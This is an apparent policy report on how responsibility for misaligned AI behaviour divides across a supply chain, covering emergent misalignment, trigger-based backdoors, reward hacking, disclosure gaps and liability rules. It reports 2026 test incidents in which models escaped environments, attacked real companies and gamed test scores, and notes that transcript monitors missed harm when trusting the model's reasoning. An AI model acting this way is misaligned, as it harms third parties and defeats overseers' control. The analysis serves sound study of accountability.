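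Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker. About half its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 when it was absent. A bank that did not know about the marker could test such a model for weeks without finding the misalignment.

All this takes very little computation. Six thousand short examples contain a few million tokens at most, about as many as the banking fine-tune used, and that fine-tune fell far below the European Commission's one-third threshold.

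### Causes and remedies

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a pattern of activity inside the affected models that grew stronger after harmful fine-tuning. In the original model, the same pattern was active mainly on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning makes the model more likely to answer as a bad character would, which would explain why the effect reaches topics that weren't in the training examples.

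In the same study, training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its behaviour. A fine-tuner can therefore repair this kind of damage as well as cause it, if it notices the damage.

The fine-tuner may not have thought to check for emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, advice on extreme sports and risky financial advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Training on banking conversations that included enough reckless advice could plausibly do the same.

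Developers can cause similar problems in their own training. Models often learn to get high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) found that when a model learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks, it also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

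Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which the company trained a model on 80 of its real training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring). Earlier models had exploited each environment, or reviewers had found it open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked imaginary third parties. It did so in 38% of runs in one later scenario, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

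Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misalignment, but flawed environments were common enough to matter. A review in spring 2026 flagged more than 10% of those in use, and nobody outside the company could have found or fixed them.

When both a developer and a fine-tuner have trained a model, someone still has to work out whose training caused the problem. In *Accountability Attribution*, Zhang, Du and colleagues propose a way to estimate how a model would have behaved if one stage of training had been skipped, without retraining it. They report that the method identified the stages behind particular behaviours in medical and financial examples. It uses the training data and technical settings from each stage, which the developer and fine-tuner in the payments case would have to share with whoever did the calculation, and neither would be keen to do so if the result might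 make it liable.

### What a downstream firm cannot undo

Fine-tuning can overwrite a developer's work, but a fine-tuner can't always produce the behaviour it wants. Hopkins and colleagues, who model the supply chain as a graph, use "dispersed control" to describe cases where an upstream firm can make a change that the downstream firm cannot reverse. Suppose the developer updates its model and false reports of approval become more common. If no training available to the fine-tuner restores the old rate, the developer controls that behaviour, and the fine-tuner can only accept it or change suppliers.

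Hopkins and colleagues also found that when a base model met certain fairness standards, the models that others fine-tuned from it faced different trade-offs between fairness and performance. This is evidence that an early design choice can limit what later firms achieve, though it concerns fairness and not deception. They compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because it is hard to tell what each ingredient contributed.

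The parts that surround a model can also interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a crisis response. A remark about a stressful day leads to a formal report to the employer, even though each part may have done roughly what its maker intended.

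Neumann and Singh call this a cascade. A test of the language model alone would miss it, because the model answered sensibly given what it received. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the unwanted report but not which part to change, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to also examine the connections between parts. They support their case with illustrations and do not measure how often cascades cause harm. The testing incidents of 2026 provide better evidence, because researchers reran parts of them with one thing changed at a time.

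### How far alignment training carries over

A developer cannot train a model on every situation its customers will create, so its control over other firms' products depends on whether good behaviour carries over from training to new situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test based on fictional dilemmas. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. Training a model on cases that closely resembled the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

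That last result suggests that repairing one known fault may not fix similar ones. If the developer in the payments case trained its model on hundreds of invoices with missing approvals, the model might stop falsely claiming that invoices were approved but still do so for payroll. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The developer is still the firm best able to improve the model for everyone, but it can't promise a deployer that the improvement will hold in the deployer's setting.

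### Four tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic then checked its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. A fourth case followed on 9 September.

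All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, which measure hacking ability by having the model break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

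| Model | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's systems and read one person's data | The run used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and copied user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
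| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's systems | The model stopped after identifying a real company |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found the first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the incidents. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

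Anthropic had trained the models, written their instructions, removed the safeguards and chosen to run the tests, while Irregular supplied the environment. The open connection resulted from what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked it properly. Anthropic did not blame Irregular and decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is close to accepting ownership of the combined risk.

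Irregular has said less in public. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a general statement from Irregular that calls for more carefully controlled testing environments and promises a white paper.

### Security failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, which was understandable because their instructions said they were offline. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It still believed that a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but it now also blamed the models for reading the evidence in a biased way and persisting recklessly with the task.

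The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time and out of context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still took harmful actions in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan in every replay only when it received an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

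Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It correctly identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The internal research model stopped by itself, which Anthropic had at first found encouraging. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would still be attacking after 200 actions would be:

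(1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.32

So it would probably have stopped soon. But if its decisions were closely linked, a model that had continued once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

These findings come from Anthropic, which made the models. Its replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly, and it relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings.

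A METR review did appear in October, but it covered a different subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

### Would one change have been enough?

Anthropic's experiments make it possible to ask, for most links in the chain, whether a change there would have prevented the harm by itself.

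| Change | Who could have made it | What the evidence suggests | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the environment | Irregular, or Anthropic by checking | The models would not have reached outside systems | Yes, in all four cases |
| State what is off limits | Anthropic | A reminder usually worked if it was recent | Perhaps |
| Provide a working way to stop | Anthropic | Two models would probably have used it | Perhaps, in two cases |
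| Keep the usual hacking safeguards on | Anthropic | They would have blocked the three cases Anthropic tested | Yes, in at least three |
| Monitor and block actions as they happen | Anthropic or Irregular | Anthropic's new monitors catch this behaviour reliably | Probably |
| Train the model differently | Anthropic | Newer models cause harm less often | No, but it lowers the risk |

The open connection is the easiest cause to identify because closing it would have protected everyone. But closing it would not have changed the models. Mythos 5 would have finished the exercise without harming anyone, and Anthropic might have learned much later how the model behaves when it reaches the internet.

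Clearer instructions might have helped, but their effect can weaken over a long task. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 immediately before its next action which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays. With three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so one sentence at the start might not have restrained the model for long. An integrator that relies on opening instructions to keep an agent within its permissions has the same problem.

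Giving models a way to give up seems more promising. The early version of Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times before the run ended. The research model's target had shut down automatically. When researchers gave that model a way to stop without penalty, it stopped every time within four turns of finding its target gone. It stopped in only 40% of replays when it was offered the same option later, while it was considering whether the internet was real.

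The usual safeguards block hacking of any kind, so they would have prevented the harm but also made the test impossible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a less restrictive check that reviews each proposed action. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. That would probably have been enough to stop Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. Ordinary customers get safeguards like these. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

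A monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the worst case. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. A supervisor that relies on an agent's account of its work can repeat the agent's mistakes, as the bank did when it accepted the payments assistant's claim that the baker had approved the transfer.

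### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly in environments that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and leaving the obstacle alone. The version trained without those environments scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much easier to work with. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, so Anthropic released the version trained without them.

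It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of alignment environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 2.8 after the extra alignment training and 4.1 in the released model.

Newer models do better. In a simulated exercise that nobody could solve within the rules, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use. Still, a customer that switched from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would have reduced its risk more than most customers could by rewriting their instructions. Choosing a model is one of the few ways a deployer can change a model's tendency to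 act harmfully, but deployers can only choose from the models developers have trained.

Milder versions of the behaviour also occur outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious and found minimal impact, but the first kind is relevant to a bank because an agent can also make a payment by submitting a form.

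After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices. Testers should seal the environment by default and verify this before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the model while it works. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. A developer can require this because it controls access to the model, but it lacks that control over firms that have already downloaded published weights.

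### Other tests in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident without any misconfiguration. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters disabled. Cyber Daily reports that AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and began investigating within an hour.

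In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI could not seal the environment, because it wanted the agents to have internet access, but it could have set clearer limits. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI was responsible for that omission, but Mythos 5 had now gone beyond its task for two separate testers, which suggests that part of the problem was already in the model. The count of 17 to two doesn't show how much worse Mythos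 5 was than OpenAI's model, since AISI may have run one more often than the other.

Meta and Google have confirmed incidents of their own. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports Google's. METR's president, Chris Painter, treated the OpenAI case as part of a pattern across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

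OpenAI's case is the hardest to attribute to divided control. Its test environment was meant to be sealed, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test calculated their scores. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test, so it could change the training, the instructions or the environment without another firm's permission. It could also have stopped the test at any time if it had known what the agents were doing.

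## Does information about the risk reach the firm that has to act?

OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, even though it had trained the models and was running the test itself. In a supply chain, the firm that knows about a problem may never have dealt with the firm that could fix it. In the payments case, each firm was in a position to know something that another firm needed.

| Information | Who can get it first | Who else needs it |
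|---|---|---|
| Known faults and test results | Developer | Fine-tuner, integrator, bank |
| Updates to the model | Developer | Fine-tuner, integrator, bank |
| Effect of fine-tuning on refusals | Fine-tuner | Integrator, bank |
| Safeguards that the design depends on | Integrator | Bank |
| Changes to approval steps | Bank | Integrator |
| Logs of what the assistant did | Bank or integrator | Fine-tuner, developer |
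| Complaints and wrongful payments | Bank | Integrator, fine-tuner, developer |

Information about faults, test results and model updates has to pass down the chain, while logs and complaints have to pass up it. Some of this information does not exist until somebody looks for it. For example, the fine-tuner could have warned the bank about weakened refusals only if it had tested for them.

### What developers publish about their models

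*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual index, checked which of 100 pieces of information each of 13 developers had made public. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Subject | Average share disclosed |
|---|---|
| Protections for firms that build on the model | 75% |
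| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release, including terms of use and change logs | 69% |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reporting | 43% |
| The model's own safeguards and how well they work | 37% |
| Risks and tests for them | 32% |
| Which products and customers use the model | 29% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |

Developers were fairly open about how customers should use a model but much less open about how it might fail. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

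All 13 published a change log, but six had no public policy on how they number and retire versions of a model. This matters to a bank that has run 30,000 tests on one version and needs to know when its results have gone out of date.

The average score had been 58 a year earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They still treat the fall as a real decline, and some developers did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing how much computation it had used for training.

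The index also covers only public information. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to document their models for the firms that build on them, and a large customer can ask for more in its contract. A bank may therefore know more than these scores suggest.

Customers' questions seem to make a difference. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more detail because they take on some of the model's risks. But Amazon, which they class as selling to businesses, scored only 39.

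### Agents without safety results of their own

A well-documented model may still reach the bank inside a poorly documented product. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the company disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four agents had a system card (a published safety report) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. A buyer could easily assume that the model's report also applied to the agent, although new tools and permissions can change what the model does.

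Business products had the largest gaps. Safety information was missing for 66% of the items on business workflow agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Companies that sell business agents tended to publish security certificates instead. These certificates show that a firm protects its data but provide little information about whether its agent exceeds its authority.

HubSpot's Breeze, a typical example, runs on OpenAI's models and lets business customers build their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot hired a firm to try to break into the system but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers use these agents, and customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. OpenAI has an easier job with its own ChatGPT Agent because it controls the model and the software around it and can see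 how people use the product.

An empty entry in the index means only that the researchers found no public information, so the company may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 gave a substantive reply.

### How explanations deteriorate

Information can also lose accuracy as firms pass it on. Hopkins and colleagues studied this using explanations of AI decisions, which some laws require. They found, in both mathematical analysis and experiments, that explanations became less faithful to what the system had done as the supply chain grew longer and wider.

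One of the chains they describe produces a hiring tool. The first component reads text from scanned documents, the second extracts the relevant details, and the third predicts how good each candidate is. The hiring tool uses that prediction. If a rejected applicant asks for a reason, the employer can point to a low score but may not know that it was low because the first component misread a qualification.

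Small losses of accuracy add up quickly when an explanation passes between firms. If each handover preserved 90% of the explanation's accuracy, about 73% would be left after three handovers (0.9³) and 53% after six. Real losses need not follow this pattern, and a written warning can stay intact through any number of handovers if each firm copies it word for word. At TSB, the suppliers' caveats were lost because SABIS sent the bank its own summary instead of the suppliers' statements.

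Hopkins and colleagues also describe "hidden interactions", connections between suppliers too far up the chain for a firm to see. Suppose the bank replaced its clerk with a second AI system that checks each payment. If this system caught 95% of wrongful transfers, as the clerk did, one task in 200,000 would end in a wrongful transfer. But if both systems used the same foundation model, the checker might accept the same false claims of approval. If it caught only half of the wrongful transfers, the rate would rise to one in 20,000.

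The bank could easily make this mistake, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two products with different names and sellers may share most of their weaknesses. The bank would need to ask both sellers which model they use, and to hear from them if they change it.

### Which risks large companies acknowledge

A company cannot pass on information about a risk it has not recognised. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 large companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in their earlier Delphi survey. The sample included the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. An AI model first classified the passages, and people then checked the result for every company and risk.

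Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge any AI risk. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose models. Eleven of these acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the other 98 companies, including the 21 banks, insurers and other financial firms, mentioned misalignment.

Companies mentioned a risk more often when the Delphi panel considered their sector more vulnerable to it, but not when the panel rated them as more responsible for it. This suggests that companies report risks to themselves more readily than risks they pose to others.

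These figures leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because Saeri and colleagues sampled companies by stock-market value, and those three were not listed. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four developers that published risk tests before release, so the 15% figure probably understates how openly the leading developers discuss misalignment. That figure also represents only two of 13 companies.

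A company may acknowledge a risk without managing it, or manage a risk it never mentions in public. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure addressed. A bank could learn from such a report that its supplier has an AI ethics committee, but not whether anyone had tested for false claims of approval.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that all large companies report on a common set of risks, plus others that depend on their sector and their role in AI. Each company would also say which measure addresses which risk. They cite the UK's requirement that listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Emissions are much easier to count than misaligned behaviour, though, so a report on misalignment would leave more room for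 vague reassurance.

### Why incidents stay with the customer

Developers also lack information from their customers. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the transparency index, acknowledged that deployers do not give them key information about how much they use the models and for what. (A developer could earn a point by admitting that it lacked some information and naming who had it, so a high score for usage data doesn't always mean that the developer knows.)

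Reports from many customers can reveal a problem that no single customer would notice. Suppose 300 small banks each make 10,000 payments a month using products built on the same model, and one payment in 10,000 is wrongful. Each bank would average one wrongful payment a month, and about 37% of the banks would see none in a given month. A bank might well treat its one case as a fluke, but a developer that heard about every case would recognise a pattern within days.

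Privacy is one reason developers do not hear about such cases. Many business customers want zero data retention, which means the AI company processes their prompts and the model's answers but does not store them. Anthropic offers this to some approved customers, with exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse. It still keeps the results of its automated safety checks.

Customers may also have information they aren't free to share. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see market-sensitive information, privileged legal material or drug safety reports. Even a customer willing to help the developer may have to remove so much from a log that the developer can no longer tell what happened.

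Fear of liability also discourages firms from sharing information about risks. Wan and colleagues think that developers may say less about risks than about capabilities because reporting a risk could invite lawsuits. A bank could reason the same way, since customers who lost money could use its email to the developer about 200 wrongful transfers as evidence. But a bank that hopes to recover its losses from its suppliers must eventually tell them what went wrong, though its lawyers may do so long after its engineers could have.

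Confidential reporting could reduce this fear, but Saeri and colleagues found few channels for it as of August 2026. The main ones are the incident reports that the EU and California require from developers of the most advanced models, and the reports on major technology failures that EU financial firms must send to regulators. A single false approval would probably be too minor to trigger any of these reports, and none requires the bank to tell the developer.

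A developer that publishes its weights gets even less information. Customers can run the model on their own computers, so the developer receives no logs unless customers send them.

### Anthropic's attempt to combine privacy and monitoring

In June 2026 Anthropic began to limit zero data retention. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day storage with Claude Fable 5 because it was worried about misuse and harmful autonomous behaviour. An attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. A system that checks each conversation separately and then deletes it would miss the connection between the requests.

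Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using the model on these terms. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. The systems send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

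One banking customer said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a similar idea, Private Safety Processing, in August. Private Safety Processing is meant to let OpenAI monitor for safety without keeping customers' prompts or the model's answers.

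Anthropic's system could help the bank more than the developer. The bank would get warnings it could not easily produce itself, and it would keep the logs it needs to investigate them. But if only the bank's staff see a warning and they don't pass it on, the developer may never learn what its model did, leaving its other customers exposed. A contract could require the bank to send the developer a description of each confirmed fault, with customers' details removed.

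Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now also find staff to review the warnings. That is feasible for the largest American banks, which advised on the design, but harder for a small firm like PocketOS.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention. Anthropic's reasoning implies that misuse spread over many sessions would be harder to detect during that time.

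The warning signs that Anthropic lists would probably not have caught the payments assistant, which used valid credentials to pay a genuine bill. To detect its false report, somebody would have had to compare the assistant's claim that the baker approved the transfer with the bank's record of what the baker did. The developer could not do that from the conversation alone if customers normally approved transfers in the bank's app. The bank could do it with ordinary software and without sharing any data.

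### Independent evaluators inside AI companies

A bank that cannot inspect a developer itself could rely on an evaluator that has access. After the testing incidents of 2026, Anthropic gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI.

Both investigations began after something had gone wrong. A bank needs the findings before it buys a model, but METR does not appear to have published any on Anthropic's incidents yet.

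Outside scrutiny has already revealed new information. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its testing incidents while preparing records for METR, seven months after the incident happened. An evaluator's report is also better evidence than the letter TSB accepted from its supplier, SABIS, because the supplier does not write the report. And since METR has investigated both AI developers, it may notice a problem that their models share.

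An outside evaluator has less power than a bank examiner because it depends on the developer's permission, whereas the examiner works for an authority that can fine a bank or order it to change. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October, Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Removals would matter most if a bank needed the details a developer considered confidential to reproduce a fault.

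METR investigated companies that already had more outside testing than most. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. A bank whose model comes from another developer gains little from METR's investigations.

An evaluator inside the developer could have found the payments model's tendency to misreport, but not what the fine-tuner, the integrator and the bank had each changed. To learn that, an evaluator would need access to those firms as well. A bank that keeps its logs in its own cloud account could let an evaluator read them there and compare them with the developer's test results, without either firm seeing the other's secrets. The bank would first have to check that its duties to customers allow this, and one of the firms would have to pay for the work.

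## Does dividing a loss weaken each firm's reason to prevent it?

All four firms in the payments case would gain from an evaluator's findings, but each might decide that its own gain was not worth the fee. This problem is common when several firms share a loss, because a firm that spends money to reduce the loss pays the whole cost and keeps only part of the saving. A division that looks fair after an accident can therefore lead every firm to do too little to prevent one.

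### Shares that add up to the whole loss

Suppose a developer and an integrator expect their product to cause losses of £20 million a year, which they split equally. Each can spend £6 million on a precaution that cuts the losses by £10 million. If both do, they spend £12 million to avoid £20 million in losses and are £8 million better off in total. But a firm that spends £6 million saves itself only £5 million, because its partner gets the other half of the saving.

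| | Integrator spends | Integrator does not spend |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends | Each firm's cost is £6 million | Developer £11 million, integrator £5 million |
| Developer does not spend | Developer £5 million, integrator £11 million | Each firm's cost is £10 million |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm is £1 million better off not spending. So both end up with costs of £10 million when they could have had costs of £6 million.

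Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for any group whose members produce a joint result. Moral hazard is the temptation to take too little care when others bear part of the loss and cannot see what you do. Two assumptions matter most. First, as Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, payments can depend only on the team's total output, because nobody can observe each member's effort. Second, the members' shares must add up to exactly that total, which is called budget balance.

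The reasoning is short if firms can adjust their precautions gradually. A firm that bears a share *s* of the loss keeps spending until another pound saves it only a pound:

*s* × (total loss prevented by the last pound) = £1

The firms' combined cost is lowest when the last pound each firm spends on prevention reduces the total loss by exactly £1. A firm would have to bear the whole loss itself to have reason to spend that much. If the firms' shares add up to the whole loss, they can't each bear all of it, so at least one firm has too little reason to spend.

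The problem gets worse as the chain gets longer. A firm that bears a fifth of a loss will pay only for precautions that prevent losses of more than five times their cost. In the earlier example, the developer could retrain its model for £3 million and prevent £8 million of losses. If it bore 20% of those losses, as it did in the baker's case, retraining would save it only £1.6 million, so it would not retrain.

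Firms that share a loss may still have enough reason to prevent it. If each precaution in the two-firm example cost £4 million, both firms would still take them. The way the precautions combine also matters. If either one alone could prevent the whole £20 million loss, a firm would save £10 million by acting if the other did not, so one of them would probably act, though each would prefer the other to. If the precautions worked only together, each firm would act as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

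AI agents can face a similar choice when they work together, because checking a plan or reporting a danger uses time and computing power but often benefits another agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) turns this into a game in which an agent can keep its reward or give up some of it to warn others of a hidden hazard.

### The same two firms under four rules

The outcome changes if the law or a contract changes what each firm stands to lose.

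| Rule | Who spends | Remaining loss | Total cost | What a court or regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Neither | £20 million | £20 million | The loss, and which firms contributed |
| One firm bears everything | That firm | £10 million | £16 million | The loss, and that the product caused it |
| Each firm bears the full loss | Both | None | £12 million | The loss, and which firms contributed |
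| A firm pays only if it was careless | Both | None | £12 million | Each firm's precautions, and what they should have been |
| Equal shares, with bargaining | Both | None | £12 million | Whether each firm kept its promises |

If the integrator bears the whole loss, it spends £6 million to save £10 million, but the developer has no reason to spend anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the liability rule leaves out will invest too little. Putting the whole loss on one firm is simplest for a court, which does not need to examine anyone's precautions. It works best when one firm controls most of the risk.

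Making each of two firms bear the full loss restores their incentive to prevent it but abandons budget balance, because together they pay £2 million for every £1 million lost. The extra £1 million could go to the state as a fine. Holmstrom thought an outsider to the team should run such a scheme, and that this gave firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships that share everything they produce. Joint and several liability does not make each firm bear the full loss, since a firm that pays the victim can recover the other firms' shares.

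The rule also gives firms a reason to hide accidents. If an accident costs a customer £1 million, the two firms would gain by paying the customer £1.5 million to keep quiet. A small firm may also refuse to enter a market where one accident could cost it far more than its share. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work when team members dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, could sometimes work while keeping the budget balanced. But a court would struggle to justify sparing one firm for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

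Both rules so far are forms of strict liability, under which a firm pays however careful it was. Under negligence, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm that the law compensates, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). Suppose a court expects each firm to take its £6 million precaution. If only one firm skips it, that firm pays for the remaining £10 million of losses. If both skip it, they split £20 million. Either way, carelessness costs a firm £10 million, which is more than the precaution, so both firms spend the £6 million.

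A negligence rule avoids Holmstrom's problem because the firms' payments no longer have to add up to the loss. If both firms have been careful, neither pays, and the customer bears any remaining loss. No loss remains in this example, but real precautions are seldom perfect. A bank that meets the standard also has little reason to limit how many risky jobs it gives its assistant, because it does not pay for the losses that still occur.

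Negligence is also the hardest rule for a court to apply. If the court required only a £2 million precaution, the firms would have no reason to do more. If it detected a skipped precaution only half the time, a firm that skipped its precaution while the other was careful would expect to pay £5 million, less than the £6 million it saved. The firm would then have the same incentive to skip the precaution as it had under equal shares.

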